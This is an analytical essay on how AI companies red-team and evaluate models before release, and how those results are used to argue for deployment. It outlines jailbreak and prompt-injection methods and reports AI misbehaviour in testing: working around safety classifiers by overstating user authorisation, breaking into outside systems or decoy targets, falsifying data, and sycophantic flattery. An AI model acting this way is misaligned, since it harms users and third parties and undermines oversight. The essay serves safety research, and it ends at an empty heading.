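# Pre-release testing of AI models and misuse after release: what internal red-teaming shows, where it misleads, and how it is used to justify deployment

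## What is tested before release, and what counts as misuse

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, test each new model before releasing it to the public. Some tests measure how much the model can help with dangerous work, such as growing a virus or breaking into a computer network. Others measure how easily a determined user could get it to help. The company publishes some of the results, usually on the day of release, and uses them to argue that the release is acceptable. Many people then use the model, a few of them with bad intentions, and what happens may or may not resemble what the testers saw.

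Most of this testing is voluntary, though the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of it a legal requirement. The report also describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be after release. Whether a particular result misled anyone depends on the kind of test, what exactly the company tested and what sort of harm it had in mind.

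### Tests, thresholds and system cards

Red-teaming means trying to make an AI system produce harmful output or take harmful actions, so that its makers can find and fix weaknesses. The testers can be people or automated attackers, which are often AI models themselves. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when the testers overlaid malicious instructions on an image.

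That image is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. Safeguards include the refusals a company trains into the model, classifiers (smaller programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), account checks, monitoring and bans. Jailbreaks can be simple. Bengio and colleagues mention one that puts the harmful question in the past tense.

An evaluation is more structured than red-teaming. It is a repeatable test with a fixed procedure and a scoring rule, and it produces a number or a judgement about the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress this difference because a fixed test can only measure harms somebody has already thought of, while a red team can look for new ones. Each can inform the other. For one test in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, collected attacks that automated red-teamers had devised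 against its earlier models, made them into a standard set, and counted how many the new model refused.

A capability evaluation, one of the two main kinds of test for dangerous abilities, measures what a model can do, usually with its safeguards removed. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions, written by virologists, about virology experiments that had gone wrong. Each question came with four to ten statements, and the model had to pick all the true ones and no others. The 36 human experts averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its threshold for concern at 31%, roughly the level that only the top fifth of experts reach, and Astra scored 55.8%. Because Astra is trained to refuse some such questions, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as correct, which was 63.1%.

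A safeguard evaluation tests how well a model's safeguards hold against people seeking what they are meant to block. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on, using a mix of harmful and harmless biology requests. The model refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Both figures are needed because a model that refused every request would get a perfect score on the first.

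Companies use safety frameworks to turn such numbers into decisions. A safety framework is a company's published rules about which abilities require which safeguards and when a model may be released. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. The frameworks centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, above which the company requires stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. The next level, "Critical", includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity.

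Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a similar pair of levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had reached the lower level but not the higher. The finding that a model is below a threshold is therefore a judgement based on several tests, even though the threshold itself may look precise.

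A system card is a company's report on these tests, their results and the safeguards it chose. The Anthropic card runs to more than 200 pages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is a short public version of the opening of the Astra card. Companies also revise these documents after publication. Within three weeks of the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations after finding that it had misconfigured the original runs.

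Red-teaming came to AI from the military, by way of computer security. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea back hundreds of years, to warfare and religion, and the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a "red team" modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour and a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the practice to find a system's weak points as an adversary would. Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 from existing red teams. At first the team looked mainly for conventional security holes and ways to fool older machine-learning models, but harmful text and images took up more of its work as generative AI spread. A 2023 US presidential order on AI used the term eight times and defined it broadly enough to include discriminatory output and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". Feffer and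 colleagues examined six early exercises, including those on GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude, and found no consensus about scope, method or disclosure. The public could see specific examples of the harmful behaviour from only three of them. The paper concludes that red-teaming, when presented as an answer to every safety worry, verges on "security theater". That is harsh, but the lack of consensus is real, and two companies that both report red-teaming may have done quite different things.

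### Who intends the harm

Misuse is when a person uses an AI product to cause harm. Misbehaviour is harm that the model causes without anyone intending it. Companies often classify it as "misalignment", a mismatch between what a model does and what people want from it. A third category is harm to a vulnerable user, where there is no attacker and the user is the one hurt. Three invented cases illustrate the differences.

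Suppose a fraudster asks a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs by itself, to copy a bank's login page and email the link to ten thousand people. He says it is a security exercise for staff, and the agent carries out the request. This counts as misuse because the agent did what a malicious user asked. It is an open question whether a safeguard should have detected the deception.

An office manager might ask an agent to free up space on a shared drive. If the agent runs into a permission error, finds an administrator's password in an old file and uses it to delete a colleague's archive, that is misbehaviour, because nobody wanted it to do so. Anthropic found milder cases during internal use of Mythos 5.1. The model sometimes worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01%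 of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task.

A fifteen-year-old tells a chatbot over several weeks that she has been skipping meals, then asks how to get through the school day without anyone noticing, and it gives her tips. She has no malicious intent, and in a narrow sense the chatbot followed her instructions. OpenAI tests for this separately. One set of evaluations covers users under 18, with topics including eating disorders and emotional reliance, and another simulates long conversations about mental health. Testing long conversations matters because a single message may look harmless even when the conversation as a whole does not.

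Small changes to the facts can make these cases harder to classify. If the fraudster asks only for the login page and the agent, unprompted, breaks into a mail server to collect addresses for him, the episode involves both misuse and misbehaviour. If the girl lies about her age and pastes in a jailbreak from a forum, she has broken the rules, and somebody could argue that she intends harm to herself. It still makes little sense to class her with the fraudster, because the measures that protect her, such as a gentler answer or a push towards a parent or counsellor, are very different from those that stop him.

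Testers need an adversary to test for misuse, but to test for misbehaviour they need only an ordinary task with a tempting shortcut. Microsoft's red team therefore plays both hostile attackers and ordinary users who stumble on a failure. Published scores sometimes combine the two categories. When Anthropic released the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it reported a single level of "misaligned behavior" that covered both the model's own deceptions and its cooperation with a user's misuse. A change in that score could come from either, so a reader interested only in misuse would have to look at its components. OpenAI separates the two more clearly for cyberattacks, treating a malicious user and a model acting without authorisation as different routes to the same damage.

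### The same model in different products

Companies often test something different from what their customers use. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, distinguish the model, a neural network that has learned some behaviour, from the product, an application that puts the model to a particular use. The system includes both, along with the monitoring, the staff and the users. They point out that a safe model can become dangerous once a developer connects it to tools, such as ones that run code or make payments. Conversely, a product built on an easily jailbroken model can be safer than the model itself if its classifiers catch most of the harmful output.

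Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the clearest illustration because they are the same model, with identical weights (the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves). Fable goes to the general public with extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos goes to vetted people and organisations with some of those blocks relaxed. In the system card, Anthropic describes Mythos inconsistently, in one passage as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having none. For a few tests, Anthropic used another variant, the "helpful-only" version, which does not have the safeguards. A result from any of these versions is some evidence about the others, but it would be a mistake to assume that the same number applies to them.

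OpenAI measured Astra's performance with and without the access it gives vetted security defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (working code that shows an attacker could use a flaw) without that access, and 92% with it. The first figure therefore understates what Astra is able to do, and the second overstates what an unvetted user can get from it.

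Safeguards also differ in smaller ways within one company's products. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it has flagged as high-risk, and separate rules to users it believes are under 18. Its monitor for misbehaviour covers ChatGPT and the Codex coding agent but excludes one of the interfaces that outside developers use because, OpenAI says, a model cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Even with the same safeguards, the risk depends on where a model is used. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of a model that helps with creative writing in one product and summarises patient records in another, where a mistake could do far more damage.

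### What counts as a gap

A gap between testing and use is a difference between what a test result led people to expect and what happened after release. If a harm occurs more often than expected, the tests missed some of it, and if it occurs less often, they overstated the danger.

Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that tests will miss some harms and overstate others. Models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. Bengio and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models tuned to sound warm made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often than more reliable models, yet scored about as well on standard tests. But test scores also often overstate how useful a model is in practice, because a test leaves out much of what makes real work hard. The same may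 well be true of criminal work, in which case a high score on virology questions would exaggerate how much help a would-be attacker gets in the laboratory.

It is harder to show that tests overstated a danger than that they understated it. Several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If no attack follows, that will be weak evidence that the tests overstated the danger, because the companies said only that they could not rule it out, and the added safeguards may be part of the reason nothing happened. Better evidence would come from measuring uplift directly, which means measuring how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with the other means they have.

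A high failure rate in a deliberately hard test is not by itself a gap. OpenAI builds many of its evaluations from conversations that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average use. One of its tests used the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises and added a decoy, a way to cheat by attacking the system running the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, running at full effort and without its usual safeguards, tried to use the decoy 55.4% of the time. That rate is not a forecast of how often the model would attack its surroundings in daily work.

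Suppose a chatbot's maker collects 1,000 conversations that the previous version got wrong, and the new version fails on 300 of them. If conversations this hard make up one in 10,000 of those in real use, and the chatbot handles all the others well, the test implies about three failures in every 100,000 conversations. If monitoring after release finds three, the test and real use agree, despite the 30% failure rate in the test. If it finds thirty, the test led people to expect too little harm, perhaps because hard conversations are more common than the company assumed. Estimating the failure rate in real use requires both the 30% and the share of conversations that are this hard. That share is easily lost once results leave the company, as some of Meta's did when they became evidence in court.

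The same applies to a favorable figure. Astra never attacked the decoy, but OpenAI cautioned that two planted targets in a set of unusually hard puzzles are weak evidence of how the model will behave on other tasks.

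## How companies produce their internal test results

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, after delaying parts of its development. *Path to Astra* (2026), an update OpenAI published two days earlier, explains the delays. Agents taking one of the company's hacking tests had broken into another organisation's systems, which OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks while it improved the isolation of its machines and extended its monitoring. Soon afterwards, OpenAI concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and from then on it required Astra models to pass a set of behaviour tests before its staff could use them widely as coding agents.

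OpenAI used the rest of its tests, which covered Astra's abilities and safeguards, to inform the release decision. It described the safeguards in an internal report, a Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on that report, and the company's leaders made the decision. The safeguards chapter of the system card summarises the report publicly but omits details that could help an attacker. Anthropic followed a similar process for Claude Mythos Preview. It described the model in a system card in April 2026 but offered it only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at hacking. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing the model's behaviour before letting staff use an early version widely.

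Some testers had unfinished models. SecureBio worked with pre-release versions of Astra, including one without safeguards. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a near-final version. Anthropic ran the tests in the Mythos Preview card on the final version, except where it notes otherwise.

### Tests of ability

The simplest tests of ability are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems used to compare many models. Outside specialists write many of these benchmarks, and testers usually score the results with an answer key or a program. ExploitBench, for example, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, and has to build an attack. Software checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes. The model has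 five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if any attempt reaches the last milestone.

Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI doubted the result because Astra might have learned about these flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 flaws disclosed after its knowledge cutoff, and it succeeded 31.5% of the time. Memory may not explain the whole drop, because the two scores were calculated differently. The 100% pools five attempts, while the 31.5% must be an average over repeated attempts, since it doesn't correspond to a whole number of flaws out of 20. Both results are for Astra with the access OpenAI gives vetted defenders.

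In biology tests, adjusting for refusals can move a model's score across the threshold for concern. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that laboratory scientists rarely write down. OpenAI set the threshold at 80%, the score experts get when their most common answer to each question is used. Astra scored 63.3%, but its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct.

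Those percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio's method leaves out refused questions, which would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. OpenAI counts every refusal as a right answer. This is sensible for deciding whether to add safeguards, but it makes the 90% an upper bound on the share of questions Astra could answer correctly. It also complicates comparisons over time. OpenAI thinks some of Astra's scores, both adjusted and unadjusted, differ from those of earlier models mostly because Astra refuses more.

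For the higher, Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI also tested a helpful-only version of Astra. It scored 0.35 on a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, below the ordinary model's 0.40, though one would expect it to do better than a version that refuses. OpenAI reported the higher score. The company chose a threshold of 0.60 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, but conceded that it was hard to know where to set it.

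OpenAI based the Critical rating in cybersecurity on a test run by its security experts as well as on benchmarks. The experts asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system. Astra could search the web and direct up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra broke into a version of the browser after 29 hours, so the experts would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day. That version turned out to lack some of the browser's normal protections. OpenAI then asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, and it succeeded after 12 more hours.

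Irregular, an outside security laboratory, got a less alarming result on hardened targets. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular chose its own targets and worked without public internet access, which may account for the difference from OpenAI's result. OpenAI describes all such results as a lower bound, since better prompting, further training or more time might bring out more ability. If so, Astra's success in OpenAI's testing is better evidence of what it can do than its failures in Irregular's.

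Companies also run out of usable tests. Astra passed three of the four thresholds OpenAI uses for its High level in biology, and OpenAI is considering retiring two of those three tests because models may have reached the limit of what they can measure. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic's formal tests for its upper thresholds have become "largely vibe checks" for the same reason. The complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic now relies on red-teaming, tabletop exercises and uplift trials, which take more judgement to interpret. But a test that every new model passes would not help anyone make a decision, even if its scores were precise.

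### Tests of refusal

OpenAI builds tests called "Production Benchmarks" from badly handled user conversations. It introduced them because its models had begun to score near the top of the older, standard tests. The score is the share of responses and actions that OpenAI's policies do not forbid. The company runs the tests without the classifiers and other protections that surround the model in its products, so that a good filter does not raise a weak model's score. In tests concerning users under 18, however, it leaves the special protections for teenagers on.

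A set of hard cases can show whether one model does better than another, and OpenAI wants it for that purpose, but the way the company collects the cases favours the newer model. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to 5% of a large pool of prompts, and chance alone decides which prompts those are. If a tester collects the prompts that drew harmful answers from the older model and gives them to both, the older one fails on all of them and the newer one on about 5%, even though the two are equally safe.

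This matters most for OpenAI's static jailbreak evaluations, a standard set of attacks that attacker models devised against earlier GPT models. OpenAI ran these too without the production safeguards, so only the model's trained refusals could block the attacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%), and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In the system card, OpenAI explains that the older model's low score is expected, given the prompts' purpose, and does not reflect how it performs in real use. OpenAI had given the same two figures in *Path to Astra* without that explanation.

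The card also includes results for the same two models on less hostile prompts. The last row of the table is an average safety score, shown here as a percentage, on a scale from 0 for a clearly forbidden response to 1 for an acceptable one.

| Test | Source of the prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe biology, jailbreaks | Attacker models aiming at earlier GPT models | 10.3% | 98.2% |
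| Severe biology, refusals | Synthetic, red-team and past user prompts | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Cybersecurity, jailbreaks | Attacker models aiming at earlier GPT models | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Cybersecurity, safety score | Past user chats | 98.3% | 97.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of safe responses to severe biology prompts was 94% or 10%, depending on who wrote the prompts. In cybersecurity, Astra does slightly worse than its predecessor on chats from real users, the reverse of their order in the jailbreak tests. These differences do not make the jailbreak results wrong, and it seems well established that Astra resists jailbreaks better. The selection of prompts cannot fully explain the improvement, since GPT-5.6 Sol refused more than half of the cybersecurity attacks, and SecureBio found a smaller improvement with its own prompts. The size of the improvement is much less certain, and the 59% figure is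 a very poor measure of how GPT-5.6 Sol behaved with its users.

To avoid testing Astra only on attacks it had been trained on, OpenAI took half of the prompts in each set from an attacker it had kept out of the training. Those prompts show whether the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks, but they don't address the choice of targets, because all the attacks targeted the earlier models.

Because a fixed prompt can't be adapted when the model refuses, OpenAI also uses attackers that read the model's replies and change tactics over several turns. Each attacker gets *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The score depends heavily on *n*. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the model passes with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 1%, that is about 90% for ten attempts and 37% for a hundred. Astra did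 better than earlier models on this test too. OpenAI regards this as promising because these attackers were quite different from the ones it had used in training.

The same arithmetic affects results on prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. In OpenAI's own test, Astra withstood the attack in 99.79% of queries. Gray Swan, a company that makes automated red-teaming tools, tested a version with safeguards on and estimated that an attacker would succeed at least once within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, down from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a failure rate of 0.21% per attempt, an attacker making 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. Counting over 15 attempts therefore explains part of the difference between the two results. Gray Swan's attacks, a curated selection from its own contests, were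 probably also harder.

### Changing the score without changing the model

Anthropic's Mythos Preview card shows how the choice of topics affects an overall score. In a test of single harmful requests in seven languages, Mythos Preview gave a harmless response 97.84% of the time, compared with 99.27% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic traced almost all of the difference to a new category, illegal and controlled substances, in which Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. Mythos Preview did better on the "higher-difficulty" version of the test, which did not include drugs. It scored 99.14% there, about the same as Opus 4.6's 99.19%. The weakness was real, but the card would have omitted it if Anthropic had not chosen to test for it.

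Anthropic also replaced its single grader for long conversations about suicide and self-harm with two, one for each topic, after noticing that earlier models sometimes referred people to crisis services late. Mythos Preview responded appropriately in 94% of conversations, give or take 7 points, and Opus 4.6 in 64%, give or take 14. If those are the usual 95% margins, each figure rests on roughly 45 conversations. The improvement is too large to be noise, but readers can't compare the 94% with a figure from an older card that used the old grader. Anthropic also changes the test conversations. For Claude Sonnet 5, it updated those about tracking and surveillance to keep up with what adversaries were doing. This makes the test more relevant but makes scores harder to compare over time. OpenAI likewise advises readers not to compare scores directly between cards.

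Even small revisions to a test can change a model's score. When OpenAI extended the Astra card on September 22 to cover two cheaper models, it ran slightly updated versions of several behaviour tests. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoy in the updated hacking exercises 59.6% of the time, up from 55.4%. Its failure rate on a test of whether a model tries to get round a denied permission rose from 5% to 7.3%.

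The scoring rule can change which of two models scores higher. On a test of medical answers for clinicians, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 64.1 and the newer GPT-6 Sol scored 59.5. Tests like this tend to reward long answers, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds the same for every 500 below. GPT-6 Sol writes much shorter answers, and after the adjustment it leads 60.8 to 60.5. The adjustment is reasonable, but without it OpenAI would have had to report a clear decline.

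Test results also depend on the instructions and safeguards around the model. OpenAI gives its agents a written policy about when to ask the user before acting. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of workplace tasks, and Astra did so in 3.4%. With it, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was more than five times Astra's without the policy but less than three times with it, and customers get the policy by default. Anthropic's Fable 5 is a more extreme case. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 at developing exploits, while Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 because Fable's classifiers detect such work and pass it to Opus 4.8.

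Programs can check whether an attack on a browser worked, but a person or an AI model has to judge whether a paragraph of text is harmful, and when there are thousands of responses, the grader is often a model. SecureBio used a jury of models to decide whether a vague answer from Astra amounted to a refusal. Graders make mistakes in both directions. In one set of tests on Astra, an automatic check flagged an attack on the decoy, but people who read the transcript found that there had been none. OpenAI found that the public grader for a benchmark of browser flaws could not reliably identify which flaw an attack had used, which limited the scores models could reach, so it built a better one. Bullwinkel and colleagues, writing about Microsoft's red team, found that AI graders can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content but are less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, cybersecurity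 and weapons, where companies most need to know whether an answer would really help someone do harm.

### Who does the testing, and with what access

OpenAI's own red-teamers can see things that outside attackers cannot, including the safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought, the private reasoning it writes before answering. With the safeguards switched on, they replay old jailbreaks, try variations on them and search for new kinds. Part of the automated work on Astra used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip, not counting the computing for the attackers. The old jailbreaks and their variations produced no working exploits on ExploitBench, but the searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them.

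Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model competent enough to do the task. This is a sensible definition of a serious jailbreak, since an attack that leaves the model bad at hacking is of little use, but the result does not show that the testers found no jailbreaks at all. They had less access than OpenAI's staff but more than an ordinary user, because they could see through a special connection which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. All four had worked with OpenAI before. The company values this because testers who know its policies and systems waste less time, but it also means that OpenAI relies for much of its outside testing on people who have learned to look where it looks.

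Human and automated testing of the same product can produce different results. At the end of September OpenAI launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra and can handle a user's email and other accounts. An automated attacker wrote malicious emails and revised each one based on the agent's response, but failed in all 2,638 attempts. Human testers, who posed as colleagues, online shops and other agents, found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for permission. OpenAI changed its instructions to the agents, retested some of the scenarios and released the product with some vulnerabilities still open. It argued that the remaining attacks were often hard to reproduce and needed a lot of preparation, as well as either very permissive users or advanced techniques.

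Some outside testers had very little time. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and it had fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read for only two of them. It was looking for deception by the model, so its results concern misbehaviour and provide little evidence about misuse. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo judged that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because the testing time was short and Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it might be in a test.

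The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, also ran short of time and did not finish testing whether people could monitor Astra when it works as an agent. It did build its own simulation of a hard hacking task, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra had never attacked the decoy in OpenAI's hacking exercises, but in 60 of the institute's 499 runs (12%) it attacked targets outside the task, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into a public software project. When the institute changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). No real systems were within reach, and Astra often suspected this, so the institute is unsure how far the behaviour would carry over. Even so, the rate of attacks varied with how the tester set up the task and worded the instructions.

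Testers' knowledge and background also limit what they can find. Anthropic hires workers through outside platforms for some of its adversarial testing and brings in government bodies and other specialists for the most dangerous subjects. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that automation cannot fully replace people, because judging harm can take expert knowledge, familiarity with a culture or a sense of how a distressed person would read a reply. A company that lacks such people will tend to miss the harms they would recognize. Anthropic, for example, runs its standard refusal tests in seven languages but its harder ones only in English.

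Microsoft's team also describes its work as a cycle in which testers break a product, engineers fix it and the testers try again. A system card mostly reports results from the end of that cycle. When OpenAI reports that old jailbreaks no longer work on Astra, it is describing attacks it already knew about and had time to defend against. It would be alarming if those attacks still worked. Passing the test shows that the fixes have held, but not how long someone with a new idea would need to break the model.

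## How test results become an argument for release

A refusal rate of 91.5% does not tell anyone whether to release a model. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra was nearly ready, it moved from results like that one to the belief that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". To get that far, a company has to assume several things that no single test can show, and companies rarely write them all down. Spelled out, the argument goes roughly like this:

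1. If the model could cause serious harm, or help someone cause it, the tests could have revealed this.
2. The model will behave in use much as it behaved in the tests.
3. The abilities that the tests measured show how much harm the model could add.
4. Safeguards that held in the tests will hold against real users.
5. The risk that remains is acceptable.

A company does not always need every premise to argue for release. If a model knows too little biology to help anyone make a weapon, it hardly matters whether users can jailbreak it. Nor would anyone need to measure precisely what a model could do without its safeguards if those safeguards were close to perfect. In practice, companies rely on several premises at once because none of them is certain.

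The next four sections examine premises 1 to 4, which are claims of fact. The claim that the remaining risk is acceptable is partly a value judgement. Someone who knew the exact probability of a disaster would still have to decide whether to accept that risk, and most of the people who would suffer in the disaster have no say in the decision. This section examines how companies defend that judgement.

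### Four ways to call a risk acceptable

The simplest defence is that the model falls below a capability threshold. If a model can't help much with a biological attack, it stays harmless in that respect even when somebody jailbreaks it or steals its weights. The company also chose the threshold before it had a finished product to sell, which makes it harder to talk itself into a release. But it is hard to show that a model can't do something, and a threshold only covers a danger that somebody thought to list. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking skills, it noted that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required it to. Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

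Once a model is over a threshold, the company has to argue from its safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model at the High level until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and at the Critical level it applies the same standard during development. The best case for this approach is that a serious attack takes many steps. OpenAI reasons that someone trying to make a known pathogen would need repeated, tailored help, so it worries less about one bad answer slipping through a single layer of its defences. If an attacker needs ten answers and runs a 20% risk of a ban each time he asks, he has about an 11% chance of getting all ten. (He could open new accounts, of course.)

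That reasoning is weaker for software. Anyone can copy a working attack on a widely used program for free, so an attacker may only have to succeed once. No number defines "sufficiently", either. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves it to the company's Safety Advisory Group and leaders to decide what counts as sufficient.

Companies also argue that a new model is safer than the one it replaces. Much of OpenAI's launch summary for Astra makes this argument, describing the model as more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, better aligned, and more careful in browsing and office work. The comparison is useful because delaying the new model keeps people on the old one. Comparisons are also easier to get right than absolute rates, since many of the faults in a test affect both models.

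Expected harm is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage each success does, so a lower failure rate does not by itself show that a new model is safer. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak test, 41% of the attacks got past GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals and 8.5% got past Astra's. Even if we take those figures at face value and assume the same number of attempts, Astra is more dangerous overall if a successful attacker can do more than about five times as much damage with it, which is conceivable for a model that can break into a browser by itself. The comparison also supports release only if the old model was safe enough, and a company could approve a long series of models this way without ever having justified the first.

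The last defence is that the benefits outweigh the risks, or that rivals already offer the same thing. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that the world is in a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give the people who protect computer systems an advantage. If attackers will soon have similar models anyway, they won't be able to use the flaws that defenders fix now. In August OpenAI had already argued that such models should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that, under a clause in the 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This isn't unreasonable, because withholding a model protects few people if a criminal can get equal help elsewhere.

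But a benefit to defenders is a reason to give defenders access, and a company can do that without a public release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. That benefit does little to justify the public version of Astra, which refuses nearly all requests to write exploits, though other benefits to ordinary users do count. The appeal to rivals has a different weakness, because each company can use the others as its baseline. If every new model adds 10% to the risk already on the market, and every company finds 10% acceptable, ten releases leave the risk more than two and a half times as high, even though no one decided to accept that much.

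### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy testers

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, praised bad ideas, and could encourage angry or impulsive users to act on their feelings. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

OpenAI explained soon afterwards that the update had done well on its standard evaluations and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for flattery, so the testers' unease was the best warning it had. It gave more weight to the evaluation and trial results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

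This case involved harm to ordinary users rather than misuse, but the reasoning is the same as in decisions about misuse. The update looked better than the previous version on everything OpenAI measured. The argument for release depended on the tests being able to reveal the harm, but none of them was designed to detect it.

A company should not necessarily hold back an update whenever its testers feel uneasy. Experienced testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out fine, and without knowing how many, it is hard to judge how much weight to give a complaint like this one. But OpenAI had much less to lose by taking another week to find out what was bothering the testers than by releasing the update as it was. It has since said that it will block a launch over such concerns even when the measurements look good.

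### Mythos and Fable: one model, two arguments

Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release, so Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that restricted them to cybersecurity work. For its later models, Anthropic turned to the split between Mythos and Fable.

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so no test of ability can show that Fable is safer to release. Anthropic's case for Fable depends on the extra classifiers, and its case for Mythos depends mostly on knowing who the users are. Releasing two versions lets the company watch what a few trusted users do with the full model before it loosens restrictions for the public, which a single decision to release or withhold would not allow. But a jailbreak that gets past Fable's classifiers gives an unvetted user much of what Mythos offers. Vetting also doesn't stop someone who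 takes over a vetted account, which OpenAI lists among the threats to its own trusted-access programme.

For biology, Anthropic argues that its safeguards limit the risk from known weapons and that its models remain below its threshold for novel ones. In November 2026 it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this higher threshold, which concerns help with creating new chemical or biological weapons. The Mythos Preview card shows the reasoning behind such a judgement. In it, Anthropic put the risk from known weapons, after safeguards, at "very low but not negligible". It thought the risk from novel weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, but attached "substantial uncertainty" to that conclusion.

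The judgement about Mythos 5.2 may well be right, but it is hard to check because Anthropic now relies so much on expert opinion. Experts can notice things a multiple-choice test would miss, but they can also get used to steady progress and find each new model only slightly more worrying than the last. Writing down which result would have led to the opposite conclusion would guard against this better than another round of testing.

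### The Hugging Face incident

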